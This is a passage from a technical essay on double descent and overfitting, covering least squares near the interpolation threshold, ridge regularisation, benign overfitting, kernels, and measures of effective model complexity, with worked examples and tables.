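For the three values of p in between, the expected error is infinite.

Below the threshold, least squares gives the right coefficients on average, so the only source of error is noise. Each input's n training values form a column. The other p − 1 columns can reproduce part of this column, and only the remainder helps to estimate the input's coefficient. The remainder lies in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions. If its length is ℓ, the coefficient's error has variance σ²/ℓ², and the average of 1/ℓ² over training sets is 1/(n − p − 1). Adding up the average variances of the p coefficients gives the first formula.

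Above the threshold, the n training inputs span only n of the p dimensions. The minimum-norm solution lies in that span, so it misses any part of the true coefficient vector outside it. Because the span is random, it contains on average a share n/p of the vector's squared length r², and the remaining r²(1 − n/p) becomes error. The noise term comes from the earlier calculation with rows and columns exchanged.

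With n = 100, σ² = 1 and r² = 4, the formulas give these values:

| Parameters (p) | Signal missed | Noise fitted | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 0.4 | 11.1 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |

The peak also appears when p stays at 100 and the sample size grows. The excess error is 3.0 with 50 examples, 10.4 with 90, 11.1 with 110 and 1.0 with 200, so doubling the sample from 50 to about 100 makes predictions much worse.

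### Why the peak sits at p = n

Two examples are enough to show the cause. Suppose their inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1), and their labels, which are pure noise, are 0 and 1. The only coefficients that fit both labels are (0, 10). The examples differ only slightly in their second input, so it takes a very large coefficient to turn that difference into a difference of 1. Now add a third input, equal to −1 for the first example and +1 for the second. The minimum-norm solution becomes roughly (0.50, 0.05, 0.50), and the sum of squared coefficients falls from 100 to 0.5. The model has more parameters and still fits the noise exactly, but with small coefficients.

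The singular values s₁, s₂, … of the training inputs measure how far the inputs spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Least squares divides by these values, so fitting noise of variance σ² adds σ²·Σ1/sᵢ² to the excess error, and a single value near zero can dominate the sum. For random inputs, the smallest singular value is roughly |√n − √p|. With n = 100, that is 2.9 at p = 50, 0.5 at p = 90 and 4.1 at p = 200. At p = n it is of the order of 1/√n, or 0.1, and noise of variance 1 in that direction adds about 100 to the error.

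Linear regression is the strongest case for counting parameters. With independent inputs of equal variance, the location of the test error peak depends only on the number of parameters p and the number of examples n, not on the coefficients or the noise level. Hastie and colleagues show that when p < n and the sample is large, the excess error is σ²·(p/n)/(1 − p/n), where σ² is the noise variance. This holds whatever the true coefficients are and however the inputs are correlated, provided that no direction has vanishing variance. The excess is about 11% of the noise variance with ten examples per parameter and about 5% with twenty. If the true relation is linear and the model includes every relevant input, a rule such as 20 participants per predictor therefore gives a known accuracy.

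Above the threshold, the scale of the inputs also matters. Suppose a researcher records a length in metres instead of centimetres, so the input's values shrink a hundredfold. Below the threshold, least squares multiplies the coefficient by 100 and predicts exactly as before. Above it, the minimum-norm fit favours small coefficients, so it relies less on that input and more on others. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, demonstrate this with Legendre polynomials, which are standard building blocks for polynomial fits. They rescaled the high-degree terms by varying amounts and averaged the test error over three target functions. With fewer terms than examples, the error depended heavily on the number of terms and not at all on the scaling. With more terms than examples, almost any large number of terms worked, and the error depended on the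 scaling instead.

### Noise and omitted inputs set the height

The height of the peak is proportional to σ². At p = 110 in the worked example, cutting the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 reduces the excess error from 11.5 to 0.5. With no noise, the peak disappears. The excess error is zero up to p = n, then rises towards r² because the model misses more of the signal as p grows.

This holds only if the model includes every relevant input. Belkin and colleagues also treat models that leave some out, and in their formula the omitted signal adds to the noise variance. They give an example with 100 relevant inputs, 40 examples, a total signal of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the researcher adds inputs in random order, the test error (noise included) starts at 1.04 for an empty model, rises to infinity around p = 40 and falls to its lowest value, 0.67, when all 100 inputs are in. But if the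 j-th squared coefficient is proportional to 1/j² and the researcher knows the order and adds the largest first, the same formula gives a minimum error of about 0.12 at p = 14, and no model with more than 40 inputs gets below 0.44. The better side of the threshold therefore depends on what the researcher knows about the inputs, even though p and n are the same in both cases.

Omitted structure can produce a peak in the error even when the data have no noise. Trefethen (2026), in *Double Descent*, sampled tanh(10x), a smooth step, at 51 evenly spaced points between −1 and 1 and fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 100. At degree 50, with 51 coefficients for 51 samples, the largest error exceeded 10⁷. This happened because a polynomial through evenly spaced points can swing enormously near the ends of the interval, an effect known since 1901, and not because of rounding. The error fell again between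 degrees 50 and 58, because the software returned a solution with small coefficients among the many exact ones, but it never approached zero. A mild penalty on the higher degrees improved the fit.

A related effect in signal processing is aliasing, in which two different functions have the same values at the sampled points. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?*, a 2021 overview, explains it with cosines. At the ten points 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95, cos(πx) equals −cos(19πx). If the true function is cos(πx) and the model contains the 20 cosines with frequencies from 0 to 19, the minimum-norm solution gives half the weight to each of these two functions. The error is then half the signal, which matches the term 1 − n/p for n = 10 and p = 20.

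*eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024) builds on this idea to divide the whole error into three parts, as an alternative to bias and variance. The first comes from patterns the model cannot express, and the second from patterns that too few examples leave undetermined. The third is aliasing, in which the fit attributes a pattern outside the model to features inside it. Aliasing is largest near the threshold and fades as the model grows. A researcher can use the model's features and the sampled inputs to calculate how strongly it will alias, before seeing any labels. This matters for the charge of circularity, because the calculation predicts where the error will peak without using the error.

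Klishin, Kutz and Manohar (2026), in *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling*, tested the same mechanism on real measurements. They reconstructed weekly maps of sea surface temperature from up to 200 sensors, using 100 typical patterns learned from earlier maps, so the patterns act as parameters and the sensors as examples. They tried 16 combinations of sensor placement, noise, map content and fitting method. The error spiked only when the data contained something the 100 patterns could not represent, such as measurement noise or finer detail in the maps, and the set of sensors was also unstable. This instability usually occurred near 100 sensors but sometimes with fewer. Regularisation removed the spike in every case.

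### A well-chosen penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression minimises the sum of squared training errors plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients. This replaces 1/sᵢ² in the formula for fitted noise with sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ)², which stays small when sᵢ is close to zero. The penalty also adds some bias, because it shrinks the fitted signal as well as the fitted noise.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that for independent Gaussian inputs the best penalty is

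λ = pσ²/r²

The best ridge penalty λ doesn't depend on n. It is larger when the labels are noisier and smaller when the signal is stronger. In the worked example λ is p/4, and Hastie and colleagues' large-sample formula for the best ridge fit gives an excess error of about 0.7 for p = 50, 1.4 for p = 90, 1.6 for p = 100, 1.7 for p = 110, 2.6 for p = 200 and 3.7 for p = 1,000. Without the penalty the error is infinite at p = 100, but the penalised model, with the same p and n, has no peak at this threshold.

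The error still rises steadily with p in this example, but now because the same total signal is divided among more inputs. Each row of the table therefore describes a harder problem. Nakkiran and colleagues also kept the problem fixed and varied only the number of random combinations of the inputs used to fit the model. They proved that, with the best penalty, a larger model is then never worse than a smaller one. They also proved that more data never hurts on average with the best penalty.

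But the penalty has to suit the data. In one of their experiments, the model had 30 inputs, 15 with variance 10 and 15 with variance 1, and nearly all of the signal was in the weak group. Without a penalty, the test error peaked near n = 15 and again at n = 30 as the sample grew. A tuned ridge penalty removed both peaks. Fifteen examples are just enough to determine the coefficients of the 15 strong inputs, and the signal in the weak inputs then acts as noise. The revised parameter-count account predicts the peak at n = 30 but not the one near n = 15.

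They also found a case where more data increases the error of a tuned ridge fit. With probability 98% an example is (1, 0) with label 1, and with probability 2% it is (0, 1) with a label of +20 or −20 at random. The best-tuned ridge fit has an expected error below 8.157 with one example and above 8.179 with two. The first coefficient needs little shrinkage and the second needs a great deal, but the same λ applies to both. The difference in error is tiny, but it rules out a general theorem that more data never increases the expected error of a tuned ridge fit.

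Researchers don't know σ² and r² in practice, but they can choose the penalty by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each training example from a model fitted to all the others. Hastie and colleagues proved that, for large samples, the resulting error matches that of the best penalty. The training data alone are therefore enough to set the right level of flexibility in this model. This partly answers the worry that "matched flexibility" is only a name for low test error.

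### When the second descent helps

In Hastie and colleagues' analysis, the usefulness of the second descent depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S = r²/σ². If S is 1 or less, the minimum-norm fit above the threshold is worse than predicting zero at every p, and its error approaches the error of predicting zero from above as p grows. If S is larger than 1, the fit beats predicting zero once p/n exceeds S/(S − 1), and the second descent reaches its lowest point at p/n = √S/(√S − 1). In the worked example S = 4, so the model needs more than 133 parameters to beat predicting zero, and the second descent is lowest at 200. The excess error there is 3.0, three times the error at p = 50.

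Xu, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models*, found a similar boundary for a model that adds up waves instead of using Gaussian inputs. They derived the limiting error on both sides of the threshold when labels are noisy. Without noise, the best model above the threshold has lower error than every model below it. Once the noise has more energy than the signal, a model with no terms has lower error than every model above the threshold.

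In another of Hastie and colleagues' models, the test error falls steadily as p grows past n and is lowest when p is very large. The label depends on 20 hidden quantities, and each observed input is a noisy measurement of a combination of them. Each new input adds information about the same 20 quantities, so the measurement errors average out. At large p, the best ridge penalty is zero even when the labels are noisy, because the measurement errors in the inputs already act like a penalty and adding another increases the test error.

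### Benign overfitting

The minimum-norm fit reproduces every noisy label, so the noise must go somewhere. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when it does no damage. The answer depends on the spectrum of the inputs, which is the list of their variances along perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest: μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₃ and so on. For the directions after the first k, they define two effective ranks:

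r_k = (Σ μᵢ) / μ_(k+1)

R_k = (Σ μᵢ)² / Σ μᵢ²

All the sums run over i > k, and the rank r_k is unrelated to the signal size r². Both ranks measure how many directions share the remaining variance. They equal m if m directions remain with equal variance, and they are close to 1 if one direction has almost all of the remaining variance.

Let k\* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant times n. The theorem states that the excess error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

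σ²·(k\*/n + n/R_k\*)

The first term is k\*/n because the k\* strongest directions act as ordinary parameters, as in the classical regime. The second is small when the weak directions are numerous and roughly equal in strength, because each then absorbs a little of the noise and hardly affects predictions. If k\* is not well below n, the noise adds at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the test error. For the fit to recover the signal, r₀, the effective rank of the whole spectrum, should also be small compared with n. Otherwise the fit loses the signal among the weak directions.

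Two example problems each have n = 100 examples, p = 10,000 inputs and a noise variance of 1. In the first, five inputs have variance 1 and the other 9,995 have variance 0.001. r₀ is 15, while r₅ and R₅ are both 9,995, so k\* is 5 and the noise term is 0.05 + 0.01. In the second, the i-th input has variance 1/i². r_k is only slightly larger than k, so it doesn't reach n until k is about 100. This makes k\*/n about 1, so the overfitting is not benign.

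The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it doesn't give an actual error. A formula that several groups derived, using methods from statistical physics, does. Choose κ so that the quantities Lᵢ = μᵢ/(μᵢ + κ) add up to n. Each Lᵢ lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of the coefficient in direction i that the fit recovers. If direction i contributes vᵢ to the variance of the labels, the expected test error, noise included, is approximately

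[n/(n − Σ Lᵢ²)] · [σ² + Σ (1 − Lᵢ)²·vᵢ]

For 200 inputs of equal variance, every Lᵢ is 0.5, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. Subtracting the noise variance leaves an excess error of 3.0, as in the table. For the two spectra above, with a signal of 4 shared equally by the first five directions, the excess error is about 0.09 in the first problem and 1.0 in the second. If all 10,000 inputs had equal variance, the excess error would be 3.97, about the same as predicting zero. These last three models all have 100 parameters per example and zero training error.

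The number of parameters still matters here, because benign overfitting requires many more weak directions than examples. But having more parameters than examples is not enough. Bartlett and colleagues show that it also depends closely on how the variance is spread across directions. For a fixed, infinite list of variances of the form 1/(i·lnᵝ(i+1)), overfitting is benign when β is greater than 1. If the variances fall like any power of i faster than 1/i, it isn't benign. Benign overfitting is easier to get when the number of inputs is finite but grows faster than n, and every direction has a small, equal amount of extra variance.

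### Kernel methods

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training inputs. This is the same as linear regression on features defined by the kernel, and the common kernels define infinitely many. Because the parameter count p is infinite for all of these kernels, it can't explain why they behave differently.

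The formula above also applies to kernels, with the kernel's own variances, called eigenvalues, in place of the inputs' variances. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) explains generalization through spectral bias, the tendency to learn features with large eigenvalues first, and task-model alignment, the extent to which the target is made of those features. The formula captures spectral bias through Lᵢ.

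Alignment affects the error even when the signal strength, kernel, noise and sample size stay the same. For the spectrum 1/i² with 100 examples, moving the whole signal from the first five features to the 1,000th raises the excess error from 1.0 to about 8.9, because L₁₀₀₀ is only 0.004. That is more than twice the error of predicting zero. Both fits match the training labels exactly, but the second attributes the signal to the wrong features.

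*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts learning methods into three classes by how their test error behaves as n grows without limit. In benign overfitting, the test error approaches the best possible value. In tempered overfitting, it settles at a finite value above that. In catastrophic overfitting, it grows without limit or, for classification, reaches the level of random guessing. Predicting the label of the single nearest neighbour is tempered, and so is unpenalised regression with the Laplace kernel, whose similarity score falls exponentially with distance. Unpenalised regression with the Gaussian kernel, whose score falls exponentially with the square of the distance, is catastrophic, as is linear regression at p = n.

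The two kernels have different errors because their eigenvalues fall at different rates. Mallinar and colleagues show that if the eigenvalues fall as 1/i^α with α greater than 1, fitted noise adds (α − 1)σ² to the error in the limit, which matches the figure of 1.0 for α = 2. The Laplace kernel's eigenvalues follow such a power law. The Gaussian kernel's fall faster than any power law, so its error has no finite limit. A ridge penalty makes both kernels benign.

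### From linear models to neural networks

Under some conditions, a very wide network behaves almost exactly like a linear model. Hastie and colleagues explain that each weight may move so little during training that the output is approximately linear in the changes to the weights. The features of this linear model are the sensitivities of the output to each weight at the random starting point, and gradient descent finds the minimum-norm solution in those features. According to Lavie and colleagues, the kernel results carry over nearly unchanged to this kind of training, called lazy training.

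The features need not be Gaussian either. Hastie and colleagues passed Gaussian inputs through a single layer with random weights and a suitable nonlinear activation, then ran minimum-norm regression on the outputs. In the large-sample limit, the bias and variance were the same as for independent Gaussian inputs. Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar pattern using random ReLU features on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the error peaked without a penalty but not with a tuned one. In convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, tuned weight decay removed most of the peak, although the best setting changed with the network's size.

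Practical networks usually learn their features, which neither the linear model nor lazy training allows for. Lavie and colleagues describe this as a kernel that adapts towards the target during training. Alignment then depends partly on training, so we can't determine it from the initial network alone.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (Martin, Biroli and Bach, 2026) analyses a network that does learn features. It has one hidden layer, and each hidden unit squares a weighted sum of the inputs. The label comes from a smaller network of the same kind, plus noise. Martin, Biroli and Bach derived equations for the test error after long training with a penalty on the weights, using some simplifying assumptions that they supported with simulations. When the labels are noisy, the error shows double descent as the sample grows, and they calculated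 the interpolation threshold for a very small penalty.

The weight count is a poor guide in this network. With d inputs, a single symmetric d × d matrix determines everything the network computes. For d = 100, a network with 100 hidden units has 10,000 weights and one with 1,000 units has 100,000, but in both cases the matrix contains only 5,050 distinct numbers. Martin and colleagues found that past a certain width smaller than d, training always reaches the best penalised solution over all such matrices. Adding more units then increases p without changing the result.

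These results may also depend on the choice of loss. Most of the exact formulas are for squared error, and *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) cites older work suggesting that some losses do not produce double descent.

Mallinar and colleagues applied their three classes of overfitting to real networks. They trained a large image network to zero training error on photographs of animals and vehicles with some of the labels flipped. The test error rose with the share of flipped labels and levelled off above zero as the training set grew, so the overfitting was tempered. They also trained a small network on a two-class version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. After a single pass through the data, its test error approached the best possible value as the sample grew, even with noisy labels. When they trained the same network until it fitted every label,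 the error stayed above that value.

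## Measures of how flexible a trained model is

Mallinar and colleagues' small network, trained on digits, had the same number of weights after one pass through the data as after full training, so parameter count cannot explain why its test error differed between the two points. An older statistical measure, called degrees of freedom or effective parameters, describes a fitted model by how closely each prediction follows its own training label.

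### Degrees of freedom at the training inputs

Suppose the inputs stay the same while the noise in the labels varies from one training set to the next. A rigid model's prediction at xᵢ hardly reacts to the noise in yᵢ, while a very flexible model's prediction moves with it. Efron's definition adds up this dependence over the n training examples:

df = (1/σ²) · Σ Cov(yᵢ, f̂(xᵢ))

The covariance measures how far the label and the prediction vary together, and σ² is the noise variance.

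This sum also gives the amount by which the training error flatters the model. Collect a fresh label yᵢ\* at each training input, and compare its squared distance from the prediction with that of the old label. Both labels have the same mean and variance, so on average the two squared distances differ only because the old label helped to determine the prediction. The difference is twice the covariance. Averaging over the examples gives

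error on fresh labels − training error = 2σ²·df/n

which holds for every training procedure, as Patil and colleagues point out.

Many models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

f̂(x) = a₁(x)y₁ + a₂(x)y₂ + … + aₙ(x)yₙ

A linear smoother predicts with a weighted sum of the training labels, where the weights depend only on the inputs. Least squares, ridge regression, kernel regression and k-nearest neighbours are all linear smoothers. Their degrees of freedom are the sum of the weights aᵢ(xᵢ) that each label has in its own prediction. In k-nearest neighbours, each training example is one of its own k neighbours and has weight 1/k, so the total is n/k. Least squares projects the n labels onto the p-dimensional space spanned by the input features, and these weights add up to the dimension of that space, so the total is p.

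A model that interpolates predicts each training label exactly, so the covariance between each label and its prediction is σ² and the model has n degrees of freedom. In the ten-point example, the degree-nine and degree-1,000 polynomials both have ten degrees of freedom, although the degree-nine polynomial predicts new points terribly and the degree-1,000 polynomial predicts them well.

Ridge regression falls between the extremes. With singular values sⱼ and penalty λ, as in the previous section, its degrees of freedom are

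df = Σ sⱼ²/(sⱼ² + λ)

Suppose three inputs have squared singular values of 100, 10 and 1, and the penalty is 10. The three terms are 0.91, 0.50 and 0.09, which sum to 1.5, so the model has three coefficients but only 1.5 degrees of freedom. The data almost completely determine the fit along the strongest direction, while the penalty shrinks it almost to zero along the weakest.

### Small models with many degrees of freedom

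Degrees of freedom can also exceed the number of coefficients. Suppose ten inputs are unrelated to the labels, their columns of training values are at right angles to one another, and a researcher keeps only the input that fits best. The final model has one coefficient but about 3.8 degrees of freedom. Each candidate fits a part of the noise whose squared size is σ² times the square of a standard normal draw, and the degrees of freedom equal the average value of the largest of the ten squared draws. The medical checklist counts every candidate predictor to guard against this kind of search, though a count of ten would be too high in this example.

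The lasso, which penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients and sets some of them to zero, also searches among inputs. But it shrinks the coefficients it keeps, which offsets the flexibility added by the search. Its degrees of freedom equal the expected number of nonzero coefficients, so counting the nonzero coefficients after training is a correct way to measure its flexibility.

Estimates of flexibility that ignore the search can be badly wrong. Boosting builds a model in steps, each correcting the errors left by earlier ones. Some statisticians had treated the boosted model as a linear smoother and added up its self-weights. Hastie's *Comment* (2008) compared this shortcut with the exact degrees of freedom on a prostate cancer data set of 67 patients and on a simulated smoothing problem, and found it far too low in both. The shortcut is exact only when the weights do not depend on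 the labels.

Janson, Fithian and Hastie's *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) calls the measure a flawed metaphor, partly because it has no upper limit. Suppose a single label is pure noise with variance 1, and a model can only answer +100 or −100, whichever is nearer. The covariance between the label and the model's answer is 100 times the average size of the noise, or about 80, so a model with one binary choice and one training example has about 80 degrees of freedom. The formula for the training error's optimism still holds, because the expected squared error is about 160 higher on a fresh label than on the training label. But the number can't be read as a count of parameters when a small change in the label makes the fit jump between widely separated options.

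### Old inputs and new inputs

Degrees of freedom describe the error on fresh labels at the inputs in the training data. That error matters in an agricultural trial that will use the same doses again, but most users of a model want predictions at new inputs. Curth gives the focus on old inputs as one reason statisticians missed double descent, and also traces the textbook intuitions about bias and variance to it.

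Error at new inputs can be much larger than error on fresh labels at the old inputs. In the regression example from the previous section, with 100 examples, a noise variance of 1 and a signal of 4, least squares with 50 parameters has a training error of 0.5. Its error is 1.5 on fresh labels at the old inputs and 2.02 at new inputs. With 110 parameters, the error at old inputs is 2, as it is for every interpolating model, but the error at new inputs is 12.5. With 1,000 parameters, the error is 2 at old inputs and 4.7 at new ones.

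Bias also differs between old and new inputs. Suppose f\*(x) = x², with training inputs at 0.3 and 0.8. At the old input 0.3, the single nearest neighbour has no bias, while the average of both neighbours is too high by 0.275. At the new input 0.5, the nearest neighbour is too low by 0.16, while the average is too high by 0.115. Curth splits the bias at a new input into two parts, one due to the difference between the neighbours' average position and the new input, and the other due to averaging flattening a curve. Each contributes about half of the 0.115. At an old input a single neighbour has neither kind of bias, so k = 1 was always best there in Curth's simulation without label noise.

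In smooth problems with many more examples than input variables, the errors at old and new inputs usually stay close, and the classical measure remains a reasonable guide. This does not hold for interpolating models. As the sample grows, the excess error of an interpolating model that generalises well can approach zero at new inputs while staying at σ² at old ones.

### Effective parameters at new inputs

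Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, adapted effective parameters to new inputs. They start from the variance of a prediction. If the noise in each label has variance σ² and the weights are fixed, the prediction at x has variance σ²·Σ aᵢ(x)². For least squares, the sum of these variances over the training inputs is pσ², so dividing by σ² gives back the parameter count. Curth and colleagues apply the same calculation to any set of m inputs:

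effective parameters = (n/m) · Σⱼ Σᵢ aᵢ(xⱼ)²

Here j indexes the chosen inputs and i the training examples. In k-nearest neighbours, each of the k neighbours has weight 1/k, so the squared weights sum to 1/k and the measure is n/k for both training inputs and new ones. For any model that averages using non-negative weights that sum to 1, the measure lies between 1 and n. Dividing n by the measure gives the effective number of neighbours the model averages over.

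The measure can be calculated exactly for minimum-norm regression with Gaussian inputs. It is n/σ² times the noise part of the excess error derived in the previous section, because that part is the variance of the prediction averaged over new inputs. With n = 100, the measure is 102 at p = 50, 1,111 at p = 110 and 11 at p = 1,000.

Least squares with 50 coefficients scores 102 because its predictions vary about twice as much at new inputs as at training inputs. With 10,000 examples it would score 50.3, close to the parameter count. Near the threshold the score far exceeds both p and n, because the model combines the labels with large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel. At p = 1,000 the model's predictions vary about as much as an average over nine neighbours, although it fits every training label exactly.

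### Matching a model to a reference regression

Patil and colleagues take another route, which works for any model, including one that is not a weighted sum of labels. They call their measure random-X degrees of freedom, where X stands for the inputs and "random" means that the test inputs are new draws. The reference is least squares with d Gaussian inputs that include everything relevant. Its test error exceeds its training error by an average of

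σ²·[d/n + d/(n − d − 1)]

The term d/n is the amount by which the training error falls below the noise variance, and the other term is the excess error at new inputs. The researcher measures the same gap between training error and error at new inputs for the model of interest, then finds the d that would produce it. This d always lies between 0 and n − 1 and need not be a whole number.

The measure has two versions. The "emergent" version uses the model's gap on the real data, so it includes errors from bias. The "intrinsic" version trains and tests the model on labels that are pure noise, to measure how readily the procedure overfits noise. For a linear smoother, the noise variance σ² cancels, and the intrinsic version depends only on the inputs and the weights.

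Applied to the running example, with n = 100, σ² = 1 and a signal of 4, the measures give these values:

| Parameters (p) | Degrees of freedom at old inputs | Effective parameters at new inputs | Random-X, intrinsic | Random-X, emergent | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 102 | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 90 | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 100 | 1,111 | 91 | 91 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 101 | 58 | 76 | 3.0 |
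| 1,000 | 100 | 11 | 41 | 79 | 3.7 |

Both measures based on noise fall after the threshold, but by different amounts. The intrinsic version can't drop below about 38 for an interpolating linear smoother with 100 examples, because fitting pure noise with zero training error creates a gap of at least σ² between training and test error. Curth and colleagues' measure excludes the model's behaviour at the training inputs and can fall towards zero. Whether a wide interpolating model counts as simple therefore depends partly on whether memorising the training labels counts as flexibility.

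Luo and Zhu (2025), in *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models*, also measure complexity by a rescaled gap between test and training error. They can estimate this gap by simulation for almost any predictive model, and report that ReLU networks behave differently from kernel models by this measure.

### Is the argument circular?

To support their charge that the new-input measures are defined through the test error, Allerbo and Schön give an identity. If the training and test labels are both pure noise with variance σ², the expected test error of a linear smoother is

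σ²·(1 + effective parameters/n)

In that case, Curth and colleagues' measure is a linear rescaling of the test error.

Real labels contain a pattern as well as noise, but for a linear smoother the measure does not depend on the pattern. In the previous section's example of a kernel with eigenvalues 1/i², moving the signal to a weak feature raised the excess error from 1.0 to 8.9. The measure stayed at about 100 because the kernel and inputs, and therefore the weights, did not change. The table gives another example, with scores of 102 and 101 at excess errors of 1.0 and 3.0. The measure therefore does not determine the test error, and its definition does not guarantee a U-shaped plot.

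For linear smoothers, a researcher can calculate the measure from the training inputs, some new inputs and the fitting procedure, before collecting any labels. The value of 1,111 at p = 110 is therefore a prediction that noise will greatly increase the error there. The objection keeps some force near the threshold, where noise causes nearly all the error, because the measure and the error are then nearly the same quantity and peak together. Plotting error against any measure that rises until the threshold and then falls will also fold the second descent back over the first, so the disappearance of the second descent is weak evidence without the shape of the resulting curve.

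For a linear smoother, Curth and colleagues' measure is the same for real and random labels, so it fails Zhang and colleagues' check. It measures flexibility, but the flexibility account also depends on how well the pattern suits the features, which must be measured separately.

Trees and boosted trees complicate the defence, because the training labels decide which examples share a leaf. The calculation still needs no test labels, but the variance formula is no longer exact. Hastie's result for boosting suggests that treating the weights as fixed understates the flexibility that comes from the search. Curth and colleagues accept that the formula is inexact and treat the measure as an amount of smoothing instead. They also tried using it to choose models. They trained boosted trees with up to 42 combinations of tree size and learning rate, and kept those that reached almost zero training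 error. Combinations with fewer effective parameters at the test inputs tended to have lower test error. They call this evidence anecdotal, but a non-circular measure should be able to pass this kind of test.

The emergent version of Patil and colleagues' measure fares worse. They calculate it by estimating the test error, for example by cross-validation, and subtracting the training error. They also need the noise variance, for which they suggest the test error of the best available model. An interpolating model has zero training error, so its score is a fixed, increasing function of its test error, and any plot of test error against this score must rise across all interpolating models. This is why the last two columns of the table rise and fall together. The score is still useful for comparing models, since it shows that a model with 1,000 parameters overfits about as much as a well-specified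 regression with 79, but it can't explain why. Allerbo and Schön's objection therefore holds for the emergent version and mostly fails for the intrinsic one, which never uses the real labels.

### Similarity between features

Allerbo and Schön's own proposal avoids prediction error altogether. A model that is linear in its coefficients turns each input x into a list of features φ(x). If two inputs have nearly parallel feature vectors, the model has to treat them alike, and if the vectors are at right angles, its prediction at one places no restriction on its prediction at the other. Feature-similarity complexity is

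FC = 1 − E[ ( φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖‖φ(x′)‖) )² ]

where x and x′ are two random inputs. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. The result is 0 when all the feature vectors are parallel and close to 1 when most are at right angles. In practice, Allerbo and Schön average over pairs from a sample. They proved that the measure rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and falls as the length scale of a Gaussian kernel grows. For k-nearest neighbours it equals 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1).

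For linear regression on p independent Gaussian inputs, the average squared cosine is 1/p, so FC is 0.98 at p = 50, 0.991 at p = 110 and 0.999 at p = 1,000. FC rises smoothly through the interpolation threshold, so test error plotted against it still shows double descent. FC does not depend on the number of training examples, which is useful for describing the model, but it has to be compared with the sample size before it can be used to assess overfitting.

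A ridge penalty changes the coefficients but not the features, so it doesn't affect FC. Allerbo and Schön intend this because they want to measure what the model could do, not the function it learned. In their comparison of two Gaussian kernel fits, the one with a shorter length scale and a heavier penalty has higher FC but fewer effective parameters. But a well-chosen penalty can remove the peak in test error, as the previous section showed, and FC cannot account for that because it doesn't reflect penalties. Allerbo and Schön note that FC also doesn't reflect hard limits on the size of the coefficients, although researchers can often rewrite such limits as changes to the features.

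Measures from the two approaches can move in opposite directions. As a random forest gains trees, FC rises because the trees differ and their average can separate more pairs of inputs, while Curth and colleagues' measure falls because the forest spreads each prediction over more training labels.

In neural networks the features change during training. Allerbo and Schön use the gradient of the output with respect to the weights as the feature vector, calculate FC at each step, and average the values, weighting each by the fall in training loss at that step. A network that does most of its learning with simple features therefore gets a low score even if its final features are complex. This version does depend on training and on the labels. However, a different averaging rule could rank networks differently. The gradients also take a lot of computation for large networks, and Allerbo and Schön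 used random samples of 20 training images in their own network experiments.

### Curvature of the training loss

MacKay proposed a measure in 1991 that Maddox, Benton and Wilson applied to large neural networks in 2020. It looks at how sharply the training loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Let θⱼ be the curvature along each of a set of perpendicular directions in weight space, and α the strength of weight decay. The effective dimension is

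Σ θⱼ/(θⱼ + α)

A direction in weight space counts as nearly one parameter if the loss curves steeply along it and nearly zero if the loss is flat, because steep curvature means the data determine the weights closely in that direction. For linear regression, the curvatures are the squared singular values, so the effective dimension has the same formula as in ridge regression and is 1.5 in the three-input example.

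Curth and colleagues point out that the measure can't explain double descent in linear regression. Without a penalty, α goes to zero and every direction with any curvature counts as one. The sum is then the smaller of n and p, so it stays at n for every model past the threshold, as the classical degrees of freedom do. They also note that the measure was developed to study error at old inputs. Their criticism does not settle whether the measure can explain double descent in neural networks, where the curvature depends on where training ended and can fall as the network grows. Calculating the measure for a large network takes a lot of computation and is numerically unstable, and it is undefined for trees, whose loss has no derivatives.

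### Estimates for neural networks

Degrees of freedom need no formula for the weights, because a researcher can alter the labels, retrain, and record how far each prediction follows its own label. Zhou and Landsittel (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Complexity via Effective Degrees of Freedom*, did this for networks with one hidden layer and yes-or-no outcomes. They flipped a tenth of the labels at a time until they had flipped every label once, and repeated the whole procedure many times. In one set of simulations, 200 labels had no connection with the inputs. With a weight decay of 0.01, networks with two inputs gave these results:

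| Weights in the network | Degrees of freedom, two binary inputs | Degrees of freedom, two continuous inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| 21 | 3.7 | 22.4 |
| 41 | 3.7 | 39.1 |

Counting weights gives almost the right measure of a network's flexibility when it has two continuous inputs, but not when it has two binary inputs. Two binary inputs have only four combinations, and a network can do no more than assign a probability to each, so weights beyond those needed to do that add no flexibility. With four binary inputs, which allow 16 combinations, the estimated flexibility levelled off at about 15.

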